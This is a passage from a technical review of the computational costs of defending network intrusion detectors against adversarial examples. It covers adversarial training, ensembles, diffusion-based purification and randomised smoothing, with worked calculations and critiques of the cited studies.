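Both slopes come from gradients that the two passes already produce, so the method adds very little computation. The angle between the two gradients also gives an early warning. In one run, it began to change about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA consistently prevented collapse with the same settings on all their datasets, which included medical images but no network traffic. Not having to tune the settings saves time, because trying ten settings would multiply the training time by ten.

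Pan compared the weights of a collapsed model with their running average, which was still robust, and tested points along the line between them. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole line, while robustness fell by 69–77%. Training can therefore drift from a robust model to a fragile one with hardly any change in the loss, so minimising the loss does not correct the drift.

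His remedy is to reset the weights to their running average when accuracy under PGD falls 8 points below its best. With this reset, a single-step method that had collapsed in half its runs reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as PGD training with weight averaging. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about 2 hours for PGD training.

The evidence for the guard is weaker than the score suggests. It triggered in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs, and Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The result is also sensitive to the threshold. In the run where the guard triggered, a threshold of 8 points led to a final score of 50.6%, but a threshold of 10 delayed the reset by one epoch, when the average itself had deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.9%.

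### Do unrealistic examples protect against realistic attacks?

PGD ignores the rules that real traffic has to obey, so most of the examples it generates could never appear on a network. There is a mathematical reason to think they might be useful anyway. Let $S$ be all changes within the bound and $\Omega$ the feasible ones. Then

$$\max_{\delta \in S \cap \Omega} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big).$$

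A model that withstands every change within the bound also withstands the feasible ones among them. But PGD only approximates the maximum on the right, and a real attacker can go outside the bound, for example by making a connection last ten times as long.

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested the idea on botnet traffic, which comes from computers that an attacker controls remotely. They trained neural networks on three sets of flows from CTU-13, a public dataset. They trained one version of each network on PGD examples and another on examples from FENCE, an attack that keeps traffic features within their constraints. FENCE finds the feature with the largest gradient, changes it, and then recalculates the features that depend on it. All of the FENCE examples but none of the PGD examples satisfied the constraints the researchers checked.

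They then attacked every network with FENCE, using 100 steps instead of the 5 used in training. The table shows the share of attacked botnet flows that each network still detected. The figure in brackets is the ROC AUC on unaltered traffic, which is the probability that the network scores a random botnet flow higher than a random benign one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

| Botnet | Ordinary training | Trained on PGD examples | Trained on FENCE examples |
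|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0% (97.5%) | 100% (97.3%) | 100% (96.6%) |
| Rbot | 84.9% (63.5%) | 100% (63.5%) | 100% (59.6%) |
| Virut | 70.8% (80.0%) | 100% (78.8%) | 100% (71.9%) |

The unrealistic PGD examples protected the networks completely against this attack and did less damage to ordinary performance than the realistic FENCE examples. Part of the reason may be that this version of PGD stopped as soon as the network made a mistake, which keeps the examples mild. PGD examples were also faster to generate, at 0.12 seconds each compared with 0.95 seconds for FENCE. Generating a million flows one at a time would therefore take 33 hours with PGD and 11 days with FENCE.

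This is the best evidence that low-compute adversarial training can protect a traffic classifier, but it covers only one realistic attack. The detection figures also lack a false positive rate, which matters because a detector that flagged every flow would detect 100% of the attacks. The ROC AUC shows that the networks still ranked ordinary flows about as well as before, but not how many false alarms they would raise at the threshold used. The Rbot network was also a poor detector to begin with.

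The same approach did much worse on text and malware. On film reviews, training on misspelled words raised accuracy against a realistic synonym attack from 12.2% to only 19.6%, while training on realistic examples raised it to 27.5%. Generating up to four times as many misspellings made no difference. On malware files, training on unrealistic examples helped little or not at all.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference partly by the direction in which each attack moves the inputs. On the botnet data, PGD and FENCE moved flows in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.97 (1 means identical directions). On malware, the realistic attack moved files in a different direction and much further. Similar directions do not guarantee full protection, though. The two text attacks scored about 0.9, and the protection was still partial. An engineer could measure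 this similarity on a few hundred flows before choosing a training method, but would still have to test the finished detector against a realistic attack.

### A weaker result on a different dataset

In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026) propose LARAR, which adds several terms to the adversarial training loss, including one based on how much an attack changes each layer's output. They trained small networks on the laboratory dataset UNSW-NB15 and allowed attacks to change each feature by 0.3 standard deviations.

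| | Ordinary network | Adversarial training | LARAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no attack | 94.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 12.5% | 27.0% | 31.5% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 8.9% | 28.7% | 33.2% |
| Accuracy under a transfer attack | 15.3% | 38.3% | 42.5% |
| Training time per epoch | 1.2 min | 2.8 min | 3.3 min |
| Time per decision | 0.8 ms | 0.8 ms | 0.8 ms |

Nasir and colleagues report that LARAR has an overhead of 18% over their adversarial training baseline, and it takes 2.75 times as long to train as the ordinary network. With LARAR, the success rate of PGD attacks falls only from 91% to 67%.

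Even these scores may overstate the defended networks' robustness. PGD is normally the stronger attack, yet both networks did slightly better against it than against FGSM. PGD's small steps may explain this. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1 from its random starting point, while FGSM moves it by the full 0.3 that the bound allows. Larger steps would probably have lowered the networks' scores against PGD. However, neither attack respected the constraints on traffic, so a real attacker would have less freedom than these attacks did.

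The layer-based term probably doesn't work as described either. The program multiplies each layer's sensitivity by a learned weight, which starts at 1, and adds the result to the loss. Because sensitivity is always positive, the program can keep reducing the loss by lowering the weights. The weights ended at about −19, and a negative weight makes the term reward sensitivity instead of penalising it. The training settings alone would produce similar values, since about 20,600 updates of up to 0.001 each would take a weight from 1 to about −19.6. LARAR's small advantage more likely comes from its other terms or from chance, which can't be ruled out because Nasir and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between runs.

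Ten attack steps should make training about 11 times as long, but the baseline took only 2.3 times as long as the ordinary network. An ordinary epoch has about 1,030 batches and takes 72 seconds, or 70 ms per batch, which is very slow for such a small network. Most of that time probably goes on loading data and other overhead that occurs once per batch, regardless of the number of attack steps. The ordinary network was also about three times the size of LARAR's, which narrows the gap further. For small traffic classifiers, $K+1$ is therefore closer to an upper limit on the increase in training time than a forecast of it.

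LARAR also includes a rule for spotting adversarial inputs during operation, which compares each layer's output for a clean input with its output for the altered version. A deployed detector receives only one of the two. If it had to generate the other with PGD, each decision would need at least ten extra passes, whereas the defence otherwise adds no computation at decision time.

Neither study settles how well adversarial training protects a detector in general. The botnet networks completely withstood a realistic attack, while the UNSW-NB15 networks mostly failed against unrealistic ones, and the studies also differ in their datasets, bounds and architectures. Arce and colleagues also argue that standard adversarial training prepares a model for one worst-case attack and ignores uncertainty about what the attacker will do. They suggest training against a range of attacks, which in their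 experiments could protect against kinds of attack the model had not seen.

### Cheaper procedures under the same name

Some researchers use "adversarial training" for a procedure that needs much less computation. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), for example, generated adversarial flows with FGSM and with a generative network and added them to the training set. Dyrmishi and colleagues call this adversarial retraining. The examples are made once, against an earlier model, and do not change as the new model learns.

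Over 20 epochs, ten-step adversarial training needs 220 passes per flow. Retraining needs 70: 20 to train the first model, 10 to attack it, and 40 to train on the doubled dataset. Retraining is likely to give weaker protection, because it covers only the first model's weaknesses and an attacker can look for new ones in the finished model.

Adversarial fine-tuning is a compromise that trains the model normally for most epochs and adversarially for the last few. Fifteen ordinary epochs and five adversarial ones also need 70 passes per flow, but this method generates its adversarial examples against the current model. For a detector that needs frequent retraining, this looks like a better use of the same computing time.

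### Paying again whenever the traffic changes

Network traffic changes, or drifts, as companies add services, users change their habits and attackers adopt new tools. Fernández-Barrios (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, notes that a detector left unchanged loses accuracy, so operators periodically retrain it on recent traffic. The $K+1$ factor applies to each retraining run.

Suppose a company retrains its detector every night, and an ordinary run takes 30 minutes on one GPU. Ten-step adversarial training would take up to 5.5 hours, raising the yearly total from about 183 GPU-hours to up to 2,008. Single-step training would take an hour a night, or 365 hours a year. All three fit into a night, but the ten-step model could be ready up to five hours later than the ordinary one, and the old detector would have to stay in service until then.

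If the ordinary run takes 3 hours, the ten-step version takes 33 hours and cannot finish before the next run is due. The company would have to use more GPUs, retrain less often or take fewer attack steps. A single-step run would take 6 hours.

The extra training costs little compared with a defence that does extra work on every decision. The busy 100 Gb/s link described earlier carries about 127,750 flows per second. Spending an extra 50 µs on each would occupy 6.4 processor cores around the clock, or about 56,000 core-hours a year. The extra training takes 1,825 GPU-hours, so it is cheaper unless a GPU-hour costs more than about 30 core-hours. A company with ten such links can also use the same trained model on all of them, whereas the total cost of the extra work on each decision would be ten times as high.

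Engineers can reduce the cost of each update by fine-tuning, which starts from the existing weights, instead of training from scratch. Lara-Gutierrez, Fernandez-Gago and Onieva (2025), in *A Framework for Drift Detection and Adaptation*, built a system called HDDAF that chooses between the two. It compares the detector's average error in two successive windows of traffic and reports drift if the difference exceeds

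$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $R$ is the range of the error (here 1), $n$ is the number of flows in a window and $\delta$ controls the chance of a false alarm. (These symbols are unrelated to the attacker's $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.) With 1,000 flows and $\delta = 10^{-7}$, the threshold is about 0.09, or 9 percentage points. HDDAF then retrains the model fully if the drift is severe and fine-tunes it if not, although the published algorithm gives no numerical definition of "severe".

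When Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues simulated drift, fine-tuning took 12 to 18 seconds and full retraining took 74 to 77 seconds. Accuracy fell from nearly 100% before the drift to between 94% and 98% after it. They used only one of the two methods in each scenario, so the results show how much faster fine-tuning is, but not how much less accurate it is than full retraining.

In HDDAF, "adversarial training" means removing suspicious samples from the training data to protect against poisoning, not the min-max procedure. The researchers list the lack of a robust loss function as a limitation. Their update times therefore include no attack steps. If the full factor of 11 applied, a 13-second update would take about 2.4 minutes and a 76-second one about 14 minutes. The real increase would be smaller because part of HDDAF consists of tree models, to which the factor does not apply.

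Fine-tuning may also undo the protection. Ordinary updates on new traffic don't train the model to stay robust, and Pan's results show that robustness can easily disappear while the training loss barely changes. A cautious engineer would include adversarial examples in every update and test the updated model with PGD before deploying it.

Faster updates do not always keep a classifier accurate, even in the absence of adversarial attacks. In *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026), conventional fine-tuning adapted poorly to changed traffic, while another method adapted better but lost much of what it had learned about older traffic. Fernández-Barrios found that retraining can do more harm than good, even when the traffic has changed. Adversarial training increases the computation wasted on each unnecessary update, so choosing when to retrain matters more.

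*IDSMorph* (2026) avoids most of these updates by using recent unlabelled traffic to reset the boundary between normal and malicious, without changing the model. Its performance fell by no more than 1 point as the network changed. A company would not have to keep repeating adversarial training, but the protection it gives might not hold after the boundary moves. An attacker who is already active also contributes some of the traffic used to set the boundary.

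A drift monitor also detects evasion poorly. If 5% of flows are malicious and all of them begin to evade the detector, the overall error rises by at most 5 percentage points, which is below HDDAF's threshold of 9. The monitor also needs correct labels to calculate the error, and analysts are unlikely to have labelled the flows the detector has just let through.

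## What do ensembles and input cleaning cost at each decision?

Ensembles and input cleaning add computation to every decision the detector makes, whereas adversarial training adds none once the detector is trained. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, and input cleaning tries to undo an attacker's changes before the detector classifies a flow.

### When several models resist better than one

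An example that fools one model may not fool another. Suppose an altered flow has a 30% chance of evading each of three detectors, independently. It evades a majority vote only if it evades at least two of them, and the chance of that is

$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.216 .$$

With five detectors, the chance that the altered flow evades the vote falls to 16%. Voting helps only if each detector catches the flow more than half the time. A flow that evades each of nine independent detectors 56% of the time evades their majority vote 64% of the time.

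Members are also rarely independent. Models trained on the same data tend to rely on the same features, so they make similar mistakes. Linear models show why this matters. Suppose two detectors score a flow as $w_1 \cdot x$ and $w_2 \cdot x$, and an attacker makes a change of length $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the first score fastest. The second score then falls by

$$\varepsilon\,\|w_2\|\cos\theta ,$$

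where $\theta$ is the angle between $w_1$ and $w_2$. If the models are nearly the same, the attack transfers almost in full, and if their weights are at right angles, it doesn't transfer at all. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that transfer depends on similarity in this way for linear models.

Engineers can train ensemble members to differ, for example with TRS, which penalises members whose loss gradients are similar. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) lists several other methods that try to reduce the weaknesses members share. Not all of them suit intrusion detection. ADP, as *Learning from Peers* (2025) describes it, encourages members to vary in the scores they give to classes other than the top-scoring one. A detector that only separates benign from malicious traffic has just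 one other class, so there is almost nothing to vary.

Diversity can also conflict with the robustness of each member. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that limiting how quickly a model's output can change with its input made each member more robust but the members more alike. Attacks then transferred more easily between them, which weakened the ensemble.

### Compute, memory and deadlines

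If member $i$ of an ensemble needs $t_i$ of processor time, each decision takes the sum of all the $t_i$, plus a little for combining the outputs. The members' memory use also adds up. Running the members in parallel cuts the wait to the slowest member's time but doesn't reduce the total work.

Suppose an ensemble's six members need 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 120 microseconds (µs). A decision takes 200 µs on one core or 120 µs on six. Either way it uses 200 µs of processor time, which is all that the 26-core sensor described earlier has for each flow. The slowest member accounts for 60% of that time. If all six use the same features, the sensor extracts them only once, so the whole system slows down less than these figures suggest. Randomised smoothing adds processor time in a similar way, but it runs one model many times instead of several models once.

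Parallel members also miss deadlines more often than a single model does. If each of six members meets the deadline for 99% of flows and their delays are independent, all six meet it for only

$$0.99^6 \approx 94.1\%$$

of flows. The share of late decisions rises from 1% to 5.9%. For the ensemble to be on time for 99% of flows, each member would have to be on time for 99.83%, so knowing each member's p99 latency is not enough. The result is better if the same pauses delay every member at once, and if they all coincide, the ensemble stays at 99%. Alternatively, the program could decide as soon as five members have answered, which would put 99.85% of decisions on time but lose whatever the slowest member would have caught.

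Meng, Su and colleagues (2020), in *ATHENA*, measured these overheads on images. Each member of their ensemble rotates, denoises or otherwise transforms the image, then classifies it with a network trained on images transformed in the same way. They used 22 members for small colour photographs and 72 for handwritten digits. Memory use was roughly proportional to the number of members, and combining the outputs took about a tenth as long as running one network. The slowest transformation took less time than running the network on the photographs, but more on the digits, where the networks were much smaller. Traffic classifiers are often small too, so work outside the models could easily take most of the time.

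The ensemble also made attacks slower. When the attacker knew all 22 members, 71.8% of the strongest examples fooled the vote, but each took 34 seconds to make, about 170 times as long as an attack on the undefended model. This delay gives a network defender limited protection, because an attacker can make a change once, offline, and reuse it on many flows. The defender also has to run all 22 models on every flow that arrives.

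### Voting and stacking on network traffic

In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) generated adversarial flows with eight attacks on one neural network and tested whether they transferred to other detectors. The flows came from NF-UQ-NIDS, which merges several public datasets. The plain ensembles combined the outputs of nine models by majority vote, by averaging the scores, or by stacking, in which another model learns how to combine them.

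| Detector | Share of adversarial flows that evaded it |
|---|---|
| Single models, on average | 56% |
| Majority vote | 60% |
| Averaged scores | 55% |
| Stacking | 52% |
| Single models after adversarial training, on average | 25% |
| Ensemble with adversarial training | 3% |

The plain ensembles needed at least nine models' computation for each decision but gave almost no protection, and PGD examples evaded them 98% of the time. (Alatawi's abstract gives 41% as the undefended average, but the recall figures agree with 56%.) Those recall figures also imply that LightGBM, a fast form of boosted decision trees, missed only about 25% of the adversarial flows on its own, but the other eight members outvoted it. Six of those eight were also tree models trained on the same data. By the same calculation, adversarial flows evaded one of these six about 44% of the time and each of the other five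 between 52% and 71% of the time, and those five alone could form a majority of the nine votes.

The 3% figure may not hold for other attacks, because the ensemble was trained on examples from the same eight attacks used in the test, with "adversarial" as a class of its own. Another classifier could identify the FGSM and PGD examples almost perfectly, so they probably contain obvious traces that a different attack would not leave. A single adversarially trained LightGBM model also achieved most of the improvement, scoring 0.95 on Alatawi's robustness index, which runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.98 for the ensemble.

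The attacker in this test also used an ordinary network as the substitute. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that attacks transferred weakly between ordinary classifiers but much better between adversarially trained ones, even when their architectures differed. An attacker who adversarially trains the substitute might therefore do much better against this kind of ensemble.

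In *SHIELD-IDS*, Zaman and Shahzad (2026) combined six models by majority vote. They argue that an attacker must fool at least four, but three are enough if ties count as benign. Under attack, the vote was 83.0% accurate on CIC-IDS-2017, a dataset of traffic from a simulated company network. Adding an anomaly filter and a smoothing step raised this to 84.5%. One undefended member, a support vector machine, scored 86.5%, but its precision and F1 score are exactly those of a rule that gives every flow the same answer, so the full defence was less accurate than such a rule.

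*A Defensive Framework Against Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Tafreshian and Zhang, 2024) reports that, on average, its defence raised detection accuracy by 35% and reduced false positives by 12.5%. However, the defence combined an ensemble with adversarial training, data balancing, new features and extensive tuning, so these averages do not isolate the ensemble's contribution.

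### Thirteen small detectors in front of the main one

Debicha and colleagues defend against their own traffic attack with a filter that checks each flow for signs of tampering before it reaches the main detector. Each of the filter's 13 sub-detectors uses one feature to estimate the probability that the flow is adversarial. Sub-detectors that detected more adversarial flows in an earlier evaluation get larger weights.

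They tried two ways of combining the estimates. In what they call Bayesian fusion, the combined probability is

$$P_{\text{adv}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i P_{\text{adv},i}}{\sum_i w_i P_{\text{adv},i} + \sum_i w_i P_{\text{clean},i}},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of sub-detector $i$. Because each sub-detector's two probabilities add up to 1, this is simply a weighted average.

Dempster–Shafer combination also allows a sub-detector to be undecided. Suppose one sub-detector assigns a belief of 0.8 to "adversarial" and 0.2 to "either", and another assigns 0.6 to "adversarial" and 0.4 to "either". The rule multiplies the beliefs, so only $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$ remains undecided and the belief in "adversarial" rises to 0.92. An average would give 0.7. If two sub-detectors contradict each other, the rule discards the contradictory part and rescales the rest. The rule treats the sub-detectors as independent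 sources of evidence, but flow features are not independent. Packet rate depends on packet count and duration, so one change can count as evidence three times.

The unprotected detectors caught 54% of the altered flows, averaged over 16 pairings of the attacker's and defender's models. Bayesian fusion raised this to 66% and Dempster–Shafer to 69%. In one pairing, however, a decision tree's detection rate fell from 50% to 39% with Bayesian fusion, which is hard to explain because a filter placed in front of a detector should only add detections.

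The complete defence took about 2.3 times as long as a single classifier. The detector in the earlier queueing example took 100 µs per flow and received 8,000 flows per second. The same slowdown would raise its time to 230 µs per flow, so one core could process only about 4,350 flows per second. Debicha and colleagues consider the delay acceptable for real-time use but give no absolute times. They also say the defence preserves performance on clean traffic because it leaves the main detector unchanged. However, the filter can raise false alarms, and they report no false positive rate for it.

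Thirteen sub-detectors may also be more than necessary. The attack never changes five of the features, such as the protocol and the port numbers, so a sub-detector that receives only one of these cannot detect tampering. A single classifier trained to recognise adversarial flows did nearly as well as the fused defence for three of the four kinds of main detector.

### A stack of classifiers and an autoencoder

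The defence in *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* also has two stages. In the first, seven classifiers feed a logistic regression model, which classifies each flow as benign or malicious. If the model classifies a flow as benign, an autoencoder checks it. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. This one learned only from benign traffic, so it should reconstruct malicious flows badly, and the defence flags any flow with a large reconstruction error. Most traffic on a real network is benign, so most flows would go through both stages.

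The researchers tested the defence on UNSW-NB15 and on NSL-KDD, an older benchmark. On NSL-KDD, it had the best F1 score over all the traffic, 84.6% compared with 81.3% for a plain nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a flow by finding the most similar flows in the training data. On UNSW-NB15, nearest neighbour scored higher, 82.9% compared with 78.6%, although the ensemble had trained on adversarial examples and nearest neighbour had not. Nearest neighbour is also one of the ensemble's seven classifiers, so the ensemble ran it on every flow and still did worse. Running nearest neighbour alone would still take a lot of computation, because a simple search compares each new flow with all 175,341 training flows.

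Adversarial training contributed most of the improvement in detection rate.

| Version of the defence | NSL-KDD | UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|
| Stack only | 72.4% | 86.1% |
| Stack and autoencoder | 77.8% | 86.2% |
| Stack with adversarial training | 90.3% | 99.8% |
| Stack with adversarial training, and autoencoder | 93.0% | 99.97% |

Some of this improvement may come from flagging more traffic of every kind. The defence's recall on unaltered UNSW-NB15 traffic was only 74%, apparently averaged over benign and malicious flows. If it caught nearly every attack, most of its errors were false alarms. The autoencoder's threshold is the 95th percentile of reconstruction errors on validation data. If those data are benign, 5% of them exceed the threshold, and the same rate on a network with ten million benign flows a day would produce about 500,000 false alarms daily.

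### Cleaning the input

An autoencoder can also clean a flow instead of flagging it. The program passes the feature record through the autoencoder and gives the detector the reconstruction in place of the original. The narrow middle layer can keep only the main patterns, so small, unusual changes tend to disappear. An autoencoder as small as the one above needs only about 10,000 multiplications per flow. An autoencoder used for cleaning must be trained on malicious traffic as well, because one trained only on benign traffic may make a malicious flow look more benign.

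Simpler cleaning can do more harm than good. Zaman and Shahzad's smoothing step replaces each feature with the median of itself and its two neighbours in the list. Neighbouring features in a flow record, unlike neighbouring pixels, may have nothing to do with each other. In the ten-packet example, the byte count of 5,000 sits between a packet count of 10 and a rate of 1.1, so the median would replace it with 10. Even if the features are first rescaled to make the numbers comparable, the median can still replace a value with one from an unrelated feature.

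Diffusion models offer a more powerful method, which researchers call adversarial purification. Merzouk, Beurier and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection*, applied it to flow records. The program first mixes the record $x_0$ with random noise $z$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;z .$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so a larger $t$ means more noise. The noise masks the attacker's small changes along with some of the real detail. Adding the noise takes a single calculation, but removing it takes $t$ runs of a neural network, one after another. Each run estimates the noise and removes a little of it. The program then passes the result to the detector.

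Merzouk and colleagues altered UNSW-NB15 flows with FGSM, which cut the detector's accuracy from 86% to 2%. Purification with 44 steps restored it to 78%, but also lowered accuracy on unaltered traffic from 86% to 80%. Using fewer steps left more of the attacker's changes in place, while adding steps destroyed too much of the record, and after 600 the detector could no longer classify it correctly.

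The reported results use the number of steps that worked best against each attack, which a defender could not know in advance. The best number was 44 for FGSM but only 17 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for very small changes, and accuracy against that attack reached only 74%. The attacks also targeted the detector without its purifier, so the results give little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who knows about the purifier.

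Realistic traffic attacks may be harder to clean. A purifier moves unusual records towards common ones, but Debicha and colleagues' attack already moves malicious flows towards the average benign flow. If the altered flow resembles ordinary traffic, the purifier may have nothing to remove and could even make the flow look more benign.

Merzouk and colleagues name computational complexity as a main obstacle, especially for inline detection, but they report no running times. Based on the layer sizes, I estimate that their detector needs about 1.3 million multiplications per flow and each cleaning step needs about 8.4 million. Forty-four steps therefore take about 370 million, or 280 times as much work as the detector. A core that performed 10 billion multiplications per second would need 37 milliseconds per flow, compared with the 200 µs available on the busy network sensor. A large GPU processing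 flows in batches might keep up, but each flow would still wait for all 44 steps. A July 2026 survey, *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems*, still describes purification as a potential direction for the field.

### Fewer cleaning steps

A diffusion model trained with 100 larger noise steps instead of 1,000 smaller ones needs fewer steps to clean an input. In Merzouk and colleagues' comparison, the best number of steps fell from 46 to 19 on UNSW-NB15 and from 54 to 11 on NSL-KDD. The two models were about equally accurate for the same total noise with standard settings, but the 1,000-step model was much more accurate on UNSW-NB15 with the best noise schedule, so the saving came with some loss of robustness. Even 11 steps take about 70 times as much computation as the detector.

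Merzouk and colleagues also suggest that the best noise variance is close to the size of the attacker's change, about 0.03 in their tests, which would make it easy to choose the number of steps. Their own results do not support this well, because their most accurate schedule on UNSW-NB15 peaked after 43 steps, with a total variance of only about 0.004.

Image researchers have cut the number of steps without losing robustness. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) needed 29 steps and 1.08 seconds per image on an NVIDIA H100 GPU, while an earlier method took 100 steps and 4.13 seconds. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.2%, about two percentage points above the previous best, which took 47 seconds per image. *DBLP* (2025) used distillation, training a faster model to reproduce the results of a slower one. It needed 0.2 seconds per image and kept state-of-the-art robustness. Flow records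 are far smaller than photographs and should take much less time, but neither method has results on traffic.

### Smaller ensembles

Using fewer models in an ensemble reduces the computation for each decision. Meng and colleagues built random ensembles with 2 to 14 members and found that larger ones generally made fewer errors under attack. Against one version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, the worst ensemble's error rate fell from 50% to 26% as members were added. Small ensembles could still be useful, since those with four or more members matched or beat PGD adversarial training in most cases. On network traffic, Alatawi found that LightGBM alone was much harder to evade than all nine models together, which suggests that the choice of members matters more than their number.

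A majority vote can also stop early without changing any decision, so it loses no robustness. Once four of six members agree, the other two cannot affect the outcome. In the earlier example, the four fastest members need 40 µs in total, so when they agree, the vote takes a fifth of the full 200 µs. The saving disappears when the members disagree, which is more likely for altered flows. Stacking does not allow this shortcut, because the final model normally needs every output.

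Ensemble members can also share their early layers and differ only in the last few. If the shared layers do 80% of one network's computation, six members take $0.8 + 6 \times 0.2 = 2$ times the computation of a single network instead of six times. But an input change that distorts the shared layers' output affects every member, and sharing makes the members more alike, which helps attacks transfer between them.

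Distilling the ensemble saves the most computation. Engineers train one small model, the student, to reproduce the ensemble's scores and deploy only the student, so each decision requires just one model run. The student may learn smoother boundaries from the averaged scores, but an attacker no longer has to fool several models at once. None of the traffic ensembles described here used shared layers or distillation, so whether their robustness, where they had any, would survive either change is unknown. Engineers can test a distilled model by attacking it directly, since adversarial examples made against the original ensemble could miss weaknesses that only the student has.

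## What does a provable guarantee cost at each decision?

An adversarially trained detector that withstands every attack its engineers try may still fail against a new one. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the detector's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. Randomised smoothing, the certified defence researchers have most often adapted to traffic, classifies many noisy copies of each input and returns the majority answer. It works with any model, but the detector has to run that model once per copy.

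### From noisy copies to a certified radius

Let $f$ be an ordinary detector, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \Pr\big[f(x+\eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The label $g(x)$ is the one $f$ is most likely to return after independent random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every feature of $x$.

Suppose $f$ labels a share $p$ of the noisy copies of a malicious flow as malicious, and $p$ is above one half. When an attacker changes the flow by $\delta$, the whole cloud of copies moves with it, some copies cross the decision boundary, and the share falls. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how far it can fall. The worst possible $f$ has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, and for that $f$ the share drops to

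$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. The share stays above one half, so the majority label survives, as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

$R$ is the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger one without knowing more about $f$ than $p$.

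Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it. In the procedure Li uses, the program first classifies 20 noisy copies and picks the most common label. It then classifies 200 fresh copies and counts how many get that label. It leaves the first 20 out of the count because they were used to choose the label, so including them would overstate its support. From the count, it calculates a lower bound on $p$ that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is above one half, the program returns the label and the radius. Otherwise it abstains, giving no answer. To avoid an abstention, about 123 of the 200 copies must get the chosen label.

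If all 200 copies agree, the lower bound is the value of $p$ at which the probability of 200 agreements is 0.001, so $p^{200} = 0.001$ and $p \approx 0.966$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the radius is $0.25 \times 1.83 \approx 0.46$. Using more copies raises the bound slowly.

| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on $p$ | Certified radius at $\sigma = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.966 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.62 |
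| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

Five times the computation extends the radius by about a third, and 500 times the computation roughly doubles it.

Stronger noise also extends the radius and needs no extra computation, but it hides details the detector relies on. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with at least a given radius. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, with a classifier that was 67% accurate on unaltered photographs. At a radius of 3, their best certified accuracy was 12%, and accuracy on unaltered photographs fell to 44%.

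### Why plain smoothing suits traffic badly

Plain smoothing adds the same amount of noise to every feature, which makes sense for pixels but not for flow records. Suppose durations run from 0 to 120 seconds, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and a TCP flag is 0 or 1. Noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ typically moves the duration by 30 seconds, which hides the difference between a one-second connection and a nine-second one. The same noise pushes a flag past the midpoint in only about 2% of noisy copies.

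The guarantee also doesn't match the changes an attacker can make. It allows the same change in every feature, so the most fragile feature limits the radius for all of them. It also covers features the attacker can't touch, such as the server's replies, and adding noise to those can make the copies disagree for no benefit. It covers only changes to existing numbers, and noise on the original packets can't represent a dummy packet, which makes the sequence longer.

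### Noise shaped to the decision boundary

*BARS*, a system Wang, Wang and colleagues presented in 2023, learns how much noise each feature can take. Before deployment, it adds noise to copies of training flows and checks which copies the detector misclassifies. It adjusts the noise so that correctly classified copies move towards the decision boundary and misclassified ones move back, which leaves most copies near the boundary in every direction. It then increases the overall noise scale until the average radius stops growing.

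In the linear version, feature $i$ has its own noise level $w_i$ and its own radius $r_i = w_i\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. If the noise level is 0.5 for packet size and 0.05 for packet timing, and all 200 copies agree, the radii are about 0.91 and 0.09. The certified region is an ellipsoid, so it doesn't cover an attacker who changes both features by their full radii. An attacker who uses 80% of the packet-size radius has 60% of the timing radius left.

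Wang and colleagues tested three neural-network detectors. Kitsune flags packets that its small autoencoders reconstruct badly, CADE flags traffic unlike any class it was trained on, and ACID sorts traffic into known classes. The times below are their batch times on an NVIDIA RTX 3090 GPU divided by the number of items. They used 10,000 copies to certify each item. The radius is averaged over all features and all benign items.

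| Detector | Radius, plain smoothing | Radius, linear BARS | Time per item, plain | Time per item, linear BARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.195 | 0.341 | 13.2 ms | 13.8 ms |
| CADE | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.53 ms | 0.58 ms |
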